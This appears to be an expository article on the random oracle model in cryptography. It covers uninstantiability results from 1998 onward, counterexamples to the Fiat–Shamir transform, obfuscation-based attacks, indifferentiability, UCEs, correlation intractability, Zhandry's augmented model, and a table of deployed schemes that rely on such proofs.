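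A limit of n^(log n) steps would be enough, because it eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it would make the signer too slow. For a message of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 10^30 steps, and anyone could make the signer do that much work by submitting a slow program.

Canetti and colleagues solved this with computationally sound (CS) proofs, which Silvio Micali had introduced in 1994. A CS proof is a short string that shows that a given program accepts a given input within t steps. Checking it takes time that grows only as a power of log t, which is about 100 for t = 10^30. Producing it takes time that depends on how long the program actually runs, even if t is much larger. In the random oracle model, an efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a convincing proof of a false statement.

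In the final scheme, the attacker does the long computation and the signer only checks a proof of the result. A message now consists of a program P, a key s and a string π. Let x be the pair (P, s) and y the oracle's value at x. The signer checks whether π is a valid CS proof that P, with key s and input x, outputs y within n^(log n) steps. If it is, the signer returns the secret key.

With a random oracle, an attacker can trigger this trap only by finding an x for which the statement is true or by producing a CS proof of a false statement, and both have negligible probability. With a real hash function, the attacker uses the function's own code as P, which makes the statement true. The function runs in polynomial time, so the attacker can produce the proof in polynomial time.

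Micali's construction of CS proofs draws on the Fiat–Shamir transform and uses a random oracle. The attack still works when a real hash function replaces that oracle, because the attacker only needs to prove a true statement, and valid proofs of true statements pass the check whichever function is used. Only the security proof relies on false statements being hard to prove, and it takes place in the random oracle model.

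There is an efficient signature scheme that no efficient attacker can forge in the random oracle model, even after requesting signatures on messages of its choice. Replacing the oracle with any efficiently computable family of functions lets an attacker forge a signature using only the public key, and get the secret key by requesting one signature. This theorem needs no unproven assumption, because secure signature schemes can be built from a random oracle alone.

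A similar construction works for encryption, assuming some encryption scheme is secure in the model. The modified encryption algorithm sends a message unencrypted if it contains a valid proof of this kind, and the decryption algorithm returns the secret key when given a specially marked ciphertext with such a proof. Canetti and colleagues say the method applies to practically any cryptographic task. Given a scheme that is secure in the model, they can construct another that is just as secure there but has no secure implementation.

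### Which claims are false

The 1998 theorem shows that a scheme can have a valid random oracle proof and still be insecure with every real hash function. It follows that no single hash family can secure every scheme that has such a proof, and that an attack on one of these schemes need not exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

No scheme in use became less secure because of this result. Full domain hash signatures with SHA-256 never run their messages as programs, so the attack does not apply to them. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that schemes in the literature had the same problem. Someone who believed in 1997 that full domain hash was secure could still believe it, but could no longer give the random oracle proof as a sufficient reason.

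The theorem also covers only hash functions that are efficient to compute. *Cryptography and Algorithmic Randomness* (2013) shows that, for signature schemes already proved secure in the model, some computable function can replace the oracle and preserve security. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a computable function can take any finite amount of time to compute, and for the 1998 scheme such a function must be too slow to use.

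### Keys longer than the input

The proof about correlation intractability needs an input as long as the key, and the attack on signatures needs a message long enough to contain the hash function's description. A natural response is to use hash functions with long keys and allow only short inputs.

This doesn't help when the input and output together are sufficiently longer than the key. Suppose the inputs and outputs both have 256 bits and the key has 400. An attacker can't submit the whole key, but can submit its first 256 bits. Let R relate each input x to every value f_s(x) for which s begins with x. There are 2^144 ways to complete the key, so x is related to at most 2^144 of the 2^256 outputs, a fraction of 2^−112. R is therefore still evasive, and the attacker still always succeeds.

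With several inputs, the attacker can submit the key one bit at a time. The i-th input consists of the number i and the i-th bit of s, and R contains the sequences in which all k outputs agree with f_s. A random oracle with 256-bit outputs agrees with a given f_s on all k inputs with probability 2^(−256k). There are 2^k keys, so the probability that it agrees with f_s for at least one key s is at most 2^(−255k).

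These arguments leave open the case where the total length of all inputs and outputs is less than the length of the key. Canetti and colleagues note that this case excludes Fiat–Shamir signatures, since a signer uses one key for an unlimited number of signatures.

They also report a positive result by Kobbi Nissim, which applies to one relation at a time. Suppose R is evasive and easy to check. Let the key consist of t random strings s_1, …, s_t, each as long as an output, and define the hash of x as the first of these strings that is not related to x. This fails only if all t strings are related to x. An attacker can feasibly find only inputs x for which at most half of all outputs are related to x, and for each such x the probability of failure is at most 2^−t. With 256-bit inputs and outputs and t = 384, the probability that the hash fails for at least one such x is at most 2^256 × 2^−384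 = 2^−128. The key has 384 × 256 = 98,304 bits, and the function protects against only the relation its designer chose. Cryptographers later greatly developed this idea of restricting the relations.

### Signing only short messages

It remained open whether signature schemes that accept only short messages could also be secure with a random function and insecure with every real hash. *On the Random-Oracle Methodology as Applied to Length-Restricted Signature Schemes* (Canetti and colleagues, 2003) showed that they can. Its construction starts from a simpler counterexample, close to one that Maurer, Renner and Holenstein proposed in *Indifferentiability, Impossibility Results on Reductions, and Applications to the Random Oracle Methodology* (2003).

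The simpler trap directly tests whether the oracle has a short description. Given a program of n bits, the signer runs it on the inputs 1, 2, …, 2n + k, where k is the security parameter, and compares the first bit of each output with the first bit of the oracle's answer. If they all match, the signer returns the secret key. For a program of 20,000 bits and k = 128, the signer makes 40,128 comparisons. A given program matches 40,128 random bits with probability 2^−40,128, and there are 2^20,000 programs of that length, so the probability that any of them passes is at most 2^−20,128. Summed over programs of every length, the probability is at most 2^−k.

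With a random oracle, almost certainly no program passes, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power who had read the entire table could not find one. If a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can use the function's own code, which passes.

The attacker must still submit the whole program, which may be much longer than the messages the signer accepts. If the signer kept a memory between signatures, the attacker could send the program in pieces, but an ordinary signer keeps only its secret key. Canetti and colleagues therefore let the attacker store the signer's memory, and give the signer a way to detect tampering.

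The attacker stores the complete state of the test as the leaves of a Merkle tree, in which each node above the leaves holds a hash of the two nodes below it. The value at the root then depends on every leaf, and the path from the root to one leaf is enough to check that leaf. The signer uses a secret key to compute an authentication tag for the root. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker asks the signer for a tag on a blank state.
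2. It adds the program one bit at a time. Each request contains the tag and the path to the position that will change. The signer checks them, writes the bit, and returns a tag for the new state.
3. It then has the signer perform the test one step at a time in the same way. When a step calls for a value of the oracle, the signer makes the query.
4. When the test succeeds, the signer returns its secret key.

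Canetti and colleagues compare this to "proving statements to a child" who forgets everything from one message to the next. The attacker can return to an earlier state of the computation but can't feasibly forge one that the computation never reached. The height of a tree grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each path is short and messages need to grow only as a power of log k. This construction also doesn't need CS proofs. A slow hash function requires more requests, but each request still takes the signer little time.

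### Three conclusions

Canetti and colleagues disagreed about what their 1998 paper meant for practice, and they printed three separate conclusions in it.

Canetti thought the random oracle model was a bad abstraction. Cryptographers also leave out operating systems and networks when they analyse a protocol, but they believe that a protocol that is secure in that simplified setting has some secure implementation. The theorem shows that a scheme can be secure in the random oracle model and have no secure implementation, and that almost any scheme can be altered slightly to make it fail in this way. Canetti also pointed out that proofs in the model lose the main benefit of a reduction. If a scheme is proved secure in the model by assuming that a well-studied problem is hard, breaking every implementation of the scheme would not give us a way to solve the problem. We would therefore have to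 judge each scheme's security separately, as we did before reductions. Canetti recommended identifying specific properties of random oracles that real functions can have, and proving schemes secure from those.

Goldreich thought nobody should have inferred security with a real hash function from random oracle proofs, since nobody had justified that inference. The theorem only gave a concrete example where the inference fails. He still found the model useful as a sanity check, because a scheme that is insecure even with a random oracle should be discarded. But so many people misunderstood the proofs that he recommended leaving them out of papers for the time being.

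Halevi was more concerned with explaining why the method seemed to work so well, and had originally hoped to prove a result that explained it. One possibility was luck, which Halevi rejected. Another was that some of the schemes were insecure and nobody had found the attacks yet. This was plausible because a random oracle proof rules out many of the easier attacks, but it would become less plausible with each year that passed without a break. The last was that existing schemes shared some unidentified feature that made it valid to infer their security from a random oracle proof. Such a feature would be hard to find, because it would have to distinguish each scheme from an almost identical one altered to be insecure with every real hash function. In the meantime, Halevi still wanted standards to use schemes with random oracle proofs over schemes without them.

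Halevi's practical advice is compatible with Canetti's criticism. A proof that eliminates a large class of attacks is a reason to prefer a scheme, even if it doesn't show that the scheme is secure. To decide how much confidence such a proof justifies, we would need to know which of Halevi's explanations is right.

### Does it matter that the schemes are unnatural?

No sensible designer would write a signing algorithm like the 1998 scheme's, which runs its messages as programs and sometimes publishes the secret key. But Bellare and Rogaway's informal condition does not exclude the scheme. It excludes schemes designed around the exact function that replaces the oracle, and the 1998 scheme was not designed around any particular function. It would fail even with a hash function invented after it was published.

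Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes were reassured that such examples were artificial, reasoning that if experts could find only contrived counterexamples, perhaps there were no natural ones. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that researchers may not have been looking for natural ones, and gave himself as an example. He also argued that a contrived example can show a conceptual problem more clearly than a realistic one, whose many details obscure it.

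Goldreich's main objection was that the distinction between contrived and natural is unreliable when there is an attacker. Cryptographers once considered it contrived to suppose that an attacker could have any ciphertext decrypted, but such attacks later harmed real systems. A designer's sense of what is typical is a poor guide because attackers deliberately put systems into untypical states. Goldreich also asked how anyone could claim that a hash function was as good as a random oracle without identifying the property of the oracle that the proof used. By this time he wanted to abolish the model, though he still thought it was a very good sanity check.

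In *The Random Oracle Model: A Twenty-Year Retrospective*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) still argue that there is no evidence that needing a random oracle in a protocol's proof indicates a real weakness in the protocol. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about what a proof guarantees and doesn't identify any weak protocol in use. But the absence of natural counterexamples is evidence only to the extent that people have looked for them, and it is strongest for schemes similar to those they have examined.

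The 1998 schemes failed because they let an outsider supply a program and behaved differently if that program computed the scheme's own hash function. Ordinary signature schemes have no reason to do this. Some proof systems, however, are designed to check claims about programs that their users supply, and in 2025 cryptographers found an attack of this kind on one such system in practical use.

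## 2001–2022: Further counterexamples, and narrower assumptions about hash functions

In the two decades after the 1998 theorem, cryptographers found similar failures in designs that people use, although most of these failures still depend on one badly behaved component. Others tried to identify the exact property of a random function that each proof relies on, hoping that a real function could have it.

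### Committing to the verifier's code

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. To show this, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that produces realistic conversations with the verifier without knowing the prover's secret. Before 2001, almost every simulator ran the verifier as a black box and rewound it after each question that the simulator couldn't answer. Barak (2008), in *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, constructed a simulator that uses the verifier's code. In simplified form, the protocol goes as follows:

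1. The prover commits to a program by sending a value z, which hides the program but prevents the prover from changing it later.
2. The verifier sends a random string r.
3. The prover shows that either the statement is true or the committed program outputs r when given z, without revealing which.

An honest prover commits to a meaningless string and relies on the statement being true. A cheating prover has to choose a program before seeing the n-bit string r, and that program outputs r with probability only 2^−n. But the simulator has the verifier's code and commits to it. That code outputs r when it receives z, so the simulator can always complete step 3.

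An honest verifier sends only random strings, so we can apply the Fiat–Shamir transform and compute r as the hash of z. The "verifier" is now a public hash function, so a cheating prover has its code. With any hash function, the prover can commit to this code and then prove any statement, true or false. Barak viewed the result as "some negative evidence" about the Fiat–Shamir transform.

Barak's protocol has more than three messages, but cryptographers usually apply the Fiat–Shamir transform to protocols with exactly three. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai used Barak's work to build a secure three-message identification scheme that the transform turns into an insecure signature scheme, whichever hash function is used. Both protocols are contrived, since they include a second way to convince the verifier that is useful only to someone who can predict the verifier's messages.

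Both are also arguments, which means convincing proofs of false statements exist but nobody can feasibly find them while the verifier is unpredictable. In a strict proof, even a prover with unlimited computing power can answer only a tiny fraction of the challenges if the statement is false. Barak left open whether the transform is secure for strict proofs. Most of the later positive results were for strict proofs, while the attacks were on arguments.

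### A task that only the model makes possible

*Separating Random Oracle Proofs from Complexity Theoretic Proofs* (Nielsen, 2002) studies a task that has a simple solution in the random oracle model and none outside it. Suppose an attacker records ciphertexts, then breaks into the receiver's computer and copies the secret key. Designers of multiparty protocols want a strong guarantee in this situation, called non-committing encryption. A simulator that knows only a message's length must be able to produce a fake ciphertext and later, once it learns the message, a secret key that decrypts the fake to that message.

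In Nielsen's solution, the sender encrypts a message m as f(x) and H(x) ⊕ m, where x is random and only the receiver can invert f. This is essentially the fast encryption scheme that Bellare and Rogaway proposed in 1993. The simulator sends f(x) and a random string r. When it learns m, it sets H(x) to r ⊕ m. The attacker can detect this only if it has already queried H at x, which would require inverting f, or if the simulator used the same x twice.

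No real scheme can do this if the receiver sends nothing after publishing a public key. Each secret key decrypts a given ciphertext to only one message, so if secret keys have 2,048 bits, the fake ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2^2048 different messages. There are 2^3000 messages of 3,000 bits, so the simulator can explain at most one in 2^952 of them. A longer key raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because the sender can always send more bits than the key contains.

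The scheme is simple, but its goal is unusual, and the result doesn't let anyone read a message. Nielsen blamed the simulator's power to choose the oracle's values, which cryptographers call programming the oracle. He defined a version of the model in which an outside observer can query the same oracle, so the simulator can't change the oracle's values. The task is impossible in this version, as it is in reality. But this version does not exclude the 1998 counterexamples. Nielsen notes that the encryption scheme of Canetti and colleagues has a security proof that involves no programming.

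### A simple scheme for sending keys

Public-key encryption is slow, so in practice the sender uses it only to transmit a random key K, then encrypts the data under K with a fast symmetric scheme. Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio (2004), in *An Uninstantiable Random-Oracle-Model Scheme for a Hybrid-Encryption Problem*, asked for a public-key scheme that is safe to combine in this way with every secure symmetric scheme. Since K is already random, the public-key part doesn't need randomness of its own, which might reduce the computation required.

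Their scheme, Hash ElGamal, works with powers of a number g. The receiver's secret key is x and the public key is X = g^x. The sender encrypts K as the pair

g^H(K), G(X^H(K)) ⊕ K,

where G and H are random oracles. The receiver raises the first part to the power x, which gives X^H(K), and can then remove the mask and recover K. In the random oracle model, the scheme meets the goal if computing g^(xy) from g^x and g^y is hard. Hash ElGamal is a special case of a scheme that other cryptographers had already proposed, and nothing about its use of the oracles looks strange.

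Bellare and colleagues proved that it fails with every choice of real functions for G and H. The weakness is that anyone who has the symmetric key K can tell whether a given ciphertext contains it, by encrypting K again and comparing. A symmetric scheme can be designed to perform this check on every message it receives. If the message contains a public-key encryption of the scheme's own key K, the scheme outputs K. Otherwise it encrypts normally. Used alone, the scheme is secure, because an attacker who doesn't know K has almost no chance of producing an encryption of it. In the combined system, however, the sender has already transmitted one, so the attacker can copy it into a message, get the sender to encrypt that message, and receive K.

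The check requires computing G and H. In the model, the symmetric scheme can't do this, because Bellare and colleagues give it a separate random oracle. With real hash functions it can, because their code is public. The symmetric scheme is contrived, and the result does not apply to Hash ElGamal combined with an ordinary cipher. But the goal was security with every secure symmetric scheme, and a designer who relied on the theorem would think they had achieved it. Bellare, who had introduced the random oracle method with Rogaway, concluded with his co-authors that it is hard to distinguish schemes that fail with every hash function from schemes that may be safe.

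### Hiding the trap in an obfuscated program

Many public-key encryption algorithms use random bits so that encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. But a database server that has to find equal records without decrypting them needs equal records to have equal ciphertexts. The Encrypt-with-Hash transform makes any such randomized scheme deterministic by replacing the random bits with a hash of the public key and the message. In the random oracle model, this protects every message that is too unpredictable to guess.

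For any one hash function H, it is easy to design an encryption scheme that defeats the transform. The encryption algorithm compares its coins with H(pk, m), where pk is the public key and m the message, and sends m unencrypted if they match. Truly random coins never match in practice, so the scheme is secure by itself. But users could avoid this problem by changing the hash function.

A scheme designed to be insecure with every hash function has to let the attacker supply the function's code. In the 1998 signature scheme, the signer ran the test and revealed the secret only if the test succeeded. With encryption, the attacker may have only the ciphertext, so the ciphertext would have to contain a program that runs the test and reveals m. But if this were an ordinary program, anyone could read m in its code.

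Indistinguishability obfuscation solves this problem. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same outputs, but no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. This guarantee can hide secrets. If a program contains m but never outputs it, then it is equivalent to a program of the same size that does not contain m. An efficient observer can't tell the obfuscated versions of these two programs apart, so the obfuscated program can't reveal m.

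Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach, in *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2015), used this to defeat Encrypt-with-Hash with every hash function. Zhandry, in *Augmented Random Oracles* (2022), presents the construction as follows. It starts with any secure encryption scheme and encrypts m in a new way:

1. It splits the coins into two parts, r_0 and r_1, and stretches r_0 into a longer string y = G(r_0) with a pseudorandom generator G.
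2. It encrypts m with the original scheme, using y as the coins.
3. It builds a program that takes the code of a function h as input, and outputs m if G(h(m)) = y and nothing otherwise.
4. It obfuscates this program, using r_1 as the obfuscator's coins, and adds the result to the ciphertext.

Applying Encrypt-with-Hash to this scheme makes r_0 part of the hash of the public key and m. The attacker writes a function h that hashes the public key and its input, then keeps the r_0 part. When the attacker runs the obfuscated program on the code of h, G(h(m)) = G(r_0) = y, so the program outputs m.

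With truly random coins, the new scheme is secure. Let r_0 have 256 bits and y have 512. An efficient attacker can't distinguish y from a truly random 512-bit string, so we can treat it as one. Only 2^256 of the 2^512 possible strings are outputs of G, so with probability at least 1 − 2^−256 no function h passes the test. The program then outputs nothing on any input, and its obfuscated version hides m.

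Obfuscation can therefore hide the trap inside a component that still meets its security definition. This makes whole transforms vulnerable, because a transform is supposed to work with every component that meets a certain definition. Brzuska and colleagues extended the attack to the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, a widely used method from the 1990s for making encryption secure against attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. They also attacked transforms for encrypting data that depends on the key and for letting a storage service recognise duplicate encrypted files.

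One of these transforms, by Bellare and Sriram Keelveedhi, formally required ciphertexts that look like random strings, though Bellare and Keelveedhi did not consider this requirement important. Brzuska and colleagues point out that the requirement may block the attack, since the obfuscated programs cryptographers knew how to produce have visible structure. The requirement would not help if someone found an obfuscator whose output looked random.

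Their results depend on how strong an obfuscator we assume. An obfuscator for circuits, which accept inputs of a fixed size, gives a component that defeats every hash function with a description shorter than a chosen length. An obfuscator for programs that accept inputs of any length removes that limit. In 2015 even obfuscation for circuits rested on fairly new and uncertain assumptions, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed it from better-studied ones. Zhandry then showed that the attacks on Encrypt-with-Hash and Fujisaki–Okamoto work without general obfuscation if we assume a version of learning with errors, the standard assumption that nobody can feasibly recover a secret from many linear equations with small random errors.

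Brzuska and colleagues say that their attacks apply to natural transforms but not to natural schemes. Nobody knew, for instance, whether Encrypt-with-Hash applied to ordinary ElGamal encryption fails with every hash function. Their result therefore gives no attack on such a combination, but users can't justify the combination by citing the general theorem about the transform.

Obfuscation can also replace a random oracle, as Susan Hohenberger, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed in 2014 for full domain hash signatures. Their hash function is an obfuscated program that computes a secret pseudorandom number from the message, then applies the public function f to it. Anyone can run the program, but the obfuscation hides the secret number, which would serve as a signature on the message. The inverter in Bellare and Rogaway's proof also chose a root first and computed the hash value from it. Murphy,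 O'Neill and Zaheri (2022) used obfuscation to construct hash functions that make Fujisaki–Okamoto, with a small modification, secure for specific encryption schemes. Such functions are far too slow to replace SHA-256, but they show that a transform can fail for some components and still be safe for others.

### Hash-based proofs and compressed ciphertexts

The next counterexample involved a construction similar to proof systems used in practice. In a protocol by Joe Kilian, the prover writes a long proof that the verifier can check by reading a few random places. The prover first sends only the root of a Merkle tree built on this proof. The verifier then chooses the places, and the prover reveals their contents along with their paths to the root. Applying the Fiat–Shamir transform to this protocol gives a short non-interactive proof, as in Micali's CS proofs.

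In 2019 James Bartusek and colleagues designed a hash function for the Merkle tree that, for a very large class of proof formats, makes the resulting system insecure whatever function replaces the verifier. Under strong assumptions, nobody can find two inputs to this tree function with the same output, so it meets the usual requirement. They also designed an interactive proof format that fails whichever two functions are used. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, note that at least one component must be contrived in each case. But the method of combining the components is standard.

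Khovratovich and colleagues also mention a 2022 result by Pedro Branco, Nico Döttling and Jesko Dujmović on an incompressible encryption scheme, and describe the scheme as natural. Incompressible encryption should protect a message even if an attacker who saw the long ciphertext, but could store only a shortened version of it, later obtains the secret key. Branco and colleagues showed that the scheme does this with a random oracle but not with a real hash function.

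Having the hash function's code could help an attacker compress a ciphertext. Fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. If part of a ciphertext uses such encryption, an attacker may be able to run the rest of the decryption procedure on encrypted data and store only the short encrypted result until the key leaks. This requires running the hash function on encrypted data, which an attacker can do with the function's code but not with only an oracle.

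### Indifferentiability

Cryptographers usually build hash functions for long inputs from a smaller component that handles fixed-size blocks. Even if that component were ideal, the way the hash function uses it could introduce a pattern. In the same paper as their simpler counterexample for signatures, Maurer and colleagues gave a definition that excludes such patterns.

Let C be a hash function built from an ideal component f. A tester has to decide whether it is querying C and f, or a random oracle R and a simulator that imitates f and may query R. C is indifferentiable from a random oracle if some efficient simulator makes these two cases indistinguishable to every efficient tester.

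The Davies–Meyer construction fails this test. It uses a block cipher E, which scrambles an n-bit block under a key r and can also be run backwards, and computes

C(k, r) = E_r(k) ⊕ k.

The tester picks any r and v and asks for the block k that E_r maps to v. In the real situation, C(k, r) always equals v ⊕ k. In the ideal one, the simulator must find a k for which R(k, r) = v ⊕ k, and each k it tries works with probability 2^−n.

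One scheme that Zhandry lists among the known failures encrypts m under the key k by choosing a random r and sending r together with O(k, r) ⊕ m. If O is a random oracle, the scheme is secure even when the message is k itself. If O is Davies–Meyer, encrypting k gives E_r(k) ⊕ k ⊕ k = E_r(k), and since r is public, anyone can invert the cipher and recover k. SHA-256 is also not indifferentiable from a random oracle, because it allows length extension. Zhandry attributes such failures to a defect in the hash function, which an indifferentiable design avoids.

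If C is indifferentiable, a security proof with a random oracle usually carries over to C, because an attacker against the scheme with C, combined with the simulator, is an attacker against the scheme with R. But this argument still requires f to be ideal. A real f has code, so the finished hash function does too, and the 1998 signature scheme is still insecure with it.

In 2011 Thomas Ristenpart, Hovav Shacham and Thomas Shrimpton showed that a protocol that is secure with a random oracle can be insecure with an indifferentiable hash function. In their example, a customer stores a file M on a server and checks that the server still has it by sending a random challenge c and asking for H(M, c). With a random oracle, a server that has deleted most of the file cannot answer. But many hash functions, including indifferentiable ones, read their input from start to finish and keep only a short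 internal state. With such a function, the server can process M, save that state, delete the file and still answer every challenge. Hashing c before M would prevent this, but both orders are secure in the random oracle model.

The usual argument fails here because the security definition splits the attacker into two stages. The first stage sees M and passes a short note to the second, which receives c. The simulator needs its earlier answers in the second stage, but the note may be too short to hold them. Definitions for deterministic encryption also split the attacker this way, so indifferentiability doesn't generally carry their proofs over either.

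### Universal computational extractors

Bellare, Hoang and Keelveedhi (2013), in *Instantiating Random Oracles via UCEs*, tried to capture what many of these schemes need in a single assumption about a real family of hash functions. The definition of a universal computational extractor (UCE) involves two attackers:

1. The first attacker, called the source, can query either a function from the family, without seeing its key, or a random oracle. It then sends a message, called the leakage, to the second attacker.
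2. The second attacker, called the distinguisher, receives the leakage and the key, and guesses which of the two the source was querying.

A family is secure if no such pair does noticeably better than guessing. The definition has to restrict the leakage, since otherwise the source could send an input with its output and the distinguisher could check them using the key. The original definition required that no efficient algorithm can find any of the source's queries from the leakage when the source queries a random oracle.

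Bellare and colleagues proved that a UCE can replace the random oracle in schemes for deterministic encryption, for encrypting messages that depend on the key, and for several other goals. The proofs apply to the schemes with real hash functions, but they require a broad assumption about those functions, which covers every source that obeys the restriction.

A year later, Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach (2014), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation and UCEs*, showed that no family satisfies the original assumption if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Their source queries a random input x, receives y, and leaks an obfuscated program that checks whether the function with a given key maps x to y. The distinguisher runs this program on the real key, and the program outputs yes if the source was querying the hash function.

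The attack counts only if the leakage hides x when y is random. Suppose the key has 256 bits and y has 512. The 2^256 keys give at most 2^256 different outputs at x, so a random y is among them with probability at most 2^−256. The program therefore almost certainly returns no for every key. Its obfuscation is then indistinguishable from the obfuscation of a program that always returns no and does not contain x, so the leakage hides x.

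One repair to the definition requires that even an algorithm with unlimited computing power can't find the queries from the leakage. Such an algorithm might extract x from the obfuscated program, so the restriction rules out the attack. The narrower assumption still supports many of the applications, and other work has used obfuscation to construct some restricted forms of UCE. But another variant, which Bellare and colleagues had proposed for Encrypt-with-Hash, is also unachievable if a strong enough obfuscator exists. A standard-looking assumption about real functions can therefore fail for the same reason as the random oracle model if it covers attackers who can use the hash function's code in unexpected ways.

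### Correlation intractability for limited relations

Diagonalization rules out correlation intractability for all evasive relations at once, but a given use of the Fiat–Shamir transform may need it for only a few. Fiat and Shamir's identification protocol is an example if we treat it as a strict proof that v is a square modulo N. In each round the prover must answer with a square root of x or of x·v, depending on the challenge bit. If v is not a square, x and x·v can't both be squares, so a cheating prover can answer at most one challenge in each round, and at most one combination of challenges over all the rounds.

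Someone who knows the factors of N can also compute that combination, because the factors make it easy to recognise squares. The challenge bit for a round has to be 0 if x is a square and 1 otherwise. To prevent cheating, the hash function only has to avoid matching this one function of the prover's first message, and we know roughly how large a circuit is needed to compute that function.

A designer can therefore fix a size limit first and then build a hash family that avoids every function f below that limit. The diagonal relation from 1998 does not rule this out, because computing f_s(s) takes a circuit as large as the hash function, and that circuit can exceed the limit.

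In 2019 Canetti, Yilei Chen and colleagues built such a family with fully homomorphic encryption. The hash function's public key is an encryption of some function g. Anyone can hash x by evaluating g on x in encrypted form, and the resulting ciphertext is the hash value. In actual use, g is a dummy function that always returns 0.

Suppose an attacker can find an x whose hash value equals f(x). If we replace the dummy with the function g that decrypts f(x) to a bit and returns the opposite bit, the attacker should succeed as often as before, because the encryption hides g. But the hash value now decrypts to g(x), the opposite of the bit that f(x) decrypts to, so it can never equal f(x). The attacker therefore could not have succeeded with the dummy either. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal trick again, this time to protect the hash function.

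This g contains the decryption key for its own encryption, so the proof also requires assuming that publishing such an encryption is safe. In the same year, Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian removed that assumption with a proof that relies only on learning with errors. For suitable protocols, the Fiat–Shamir transform is therefore provably secure with a real hash function under a standard assumption.

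These hash functions are much slower than SHA-256, and the proofs need protocols for which someone with a trapdoor, like the factors of N, can compute the bad challenges. This doesn't work for general arguments, because convincing answers to most challenges may exist even if the statement is false, so there may be no small set of bad challenges to avoid. According to Khovratovich and colleagues, the results so far mainly cover deterministic computations, with only limited use of secret inputs. They think their 2025 attack is another reason to continue this work, and ask whether the approach can become practical.

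Real hash functions can have either of two desirable properties, but Zhandry shows that no function has both if a certain strong form of obfuscation exists. The first property, anti-lossiness, is that no choice of key makes the hash of a random input predictable. The second is that nobody can recover an input from its hash, even with the help of extra information that doesn't reveal the input by itself. This limits the argument that if a slow hash function can have some property, a well-designed fast one like SHA-256 probably has it too. If such obfuscation exists, SHA-256 can't have every desirable property that some hash function can have.

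### Giving the oracle something like code

Zhandry took the opposite approach and kept the random oracle, but changed the model so that known failures would appear in it. He sorted them into five groups:

| What goes wrong | Example | What Zhandry concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A scheme fails with a particular hash function | Encrypting a key with Davies–Meyer | Use a better hash function |
| For every hash function, some scheme fails | Encrypt-with-Hash with a component that recognises that function | Let components query the oracle, and the proof disappears |
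| A scheme fails with every hash function | The 1998 signatures | Change the model |
| A simulator chooses the oracle's values | Non-committing encryption | Forbid this in the definition |
| Certain kinds of proof without an oracle are impossible, but nobody knows an attack | Fiat–Shamir for strict proofs in general | The scheme may be secure or insecure |

Some earlier modifications of the model forbade security proofs from programming the oracle, and others forbade them from looking at the attacker's queries. Zhandry points out that a basic form of security for Encrypt-with-Hash has a proof that does neither, yet the transform still fails with every hash function. A proof that uses none of the special powers in Bellare and Rogaway's reduction can therefore still be unreliable for real hash functions.

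The schemes that fail with every hash function all depend on the function having code, which an attacker can put into a proof system, an obfuscator or a homomorphic encryption scheme. The details of that code matter very little. Zhandry's augmented random oracle model therefore adds a second oracle M, which can query the random oracle O. For example, M might be an obfuscator that accepts programs containing the instruction "query O at this input". This instruction replaces the hash function's code.

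The attacker and the scheme's components can use M, while the construction that combines them uses only O. A security proof has to work for every M that makes a limited number of queries to O and that an efficient algorithm can imitate, so nobody needs to predict which tool an attacker will use.

Encrypt-with-Hash is insecure in this model, as it is in reality, and the attack is nearly the same as the one with the obfuscated program. Zhandry also proves that the transform is secure in the model if the original encryption scheme is lossy. A lossy scheme has an alternative kind of public key that looks normal, but under which a ciphertext contains almost no information about the message. The scheme with the trap can't be lossy, because its obfuscated program determines m even if nobody can extract m. Lossy schemes are efficient and follow from most standard tools, so this requirement is fairly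 easy to meet. Fujisaki–Okamoto remains insecure in the model even with a lossy scheme, and Zhandry designed a different construction to replace it.

In the model, the Fiat–Shamir transform is insecure for arguments in general, but it is sound for three-message strict proofs if everyone hashes the prover's first message together with a public random string somewhat longer than the prover's two messages combined. Proving such a general result without an idealized model is probably out of reach.

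Zhandry proves that the model adds nothing for a complete scheme with an ordinary, single-stage security definition, because the attacker can imitate M without help. A transform that fails in the model may therefore become a scheme that is secure in the model once its components are filled in. This means the model is useful only if the designer describes every cryptographic component by its security property alone, and Zhandry gives no formal test for whether a description does this. Even then, a proof in the model shows resistance to the known kinds of attack, not security with SHA-256.

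The proof system that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked in 2025 is an argument, because the prover's secret input enters only through a commitment that is computationally hard to break. Zhandry's positive theorem about the Fiat–Shamir transform does not cover this system.

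## 1996–2026: How schemes with random oracle proofs have fared in use

While cryptographers were building these counterexamples, engineers kept adopting schemes with random oracle proofs. Some of those schemes have since had security problems, with causes ranging from a broken hash function to two values missing from a line of code. We can judge how far the model is responsible by asking whether each attack would still work if the hash function were truly random. If it would, the mistake is in the proof or the software, and a better hash function would not fix it.

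### What rests on these proofs

| Scheme | Typical use | What the proof treats as random |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-OAEP | Encrypting keys and short messages | Two hash functions that scramble the message before RSA |
| RSA-PSS | Certificates and secure web connections | The hash of the message and a random string |
| Schnorr-type signatures, such as Ed25519 | Remote logins, messaging, Bitcoin | The hash that produces the challenge |
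| ML-KEM | Agreeing on keys in a way that resists quantum computers | The hashes that produce the encryption coins and the final key |
| ML-DSA | Signatures that resist quantum computers | The hash that produces the challenge |
| Hash-based proof systems | Checking batches of blockchain transactions | The hashes that produce the challenges and build the Merkle trees |

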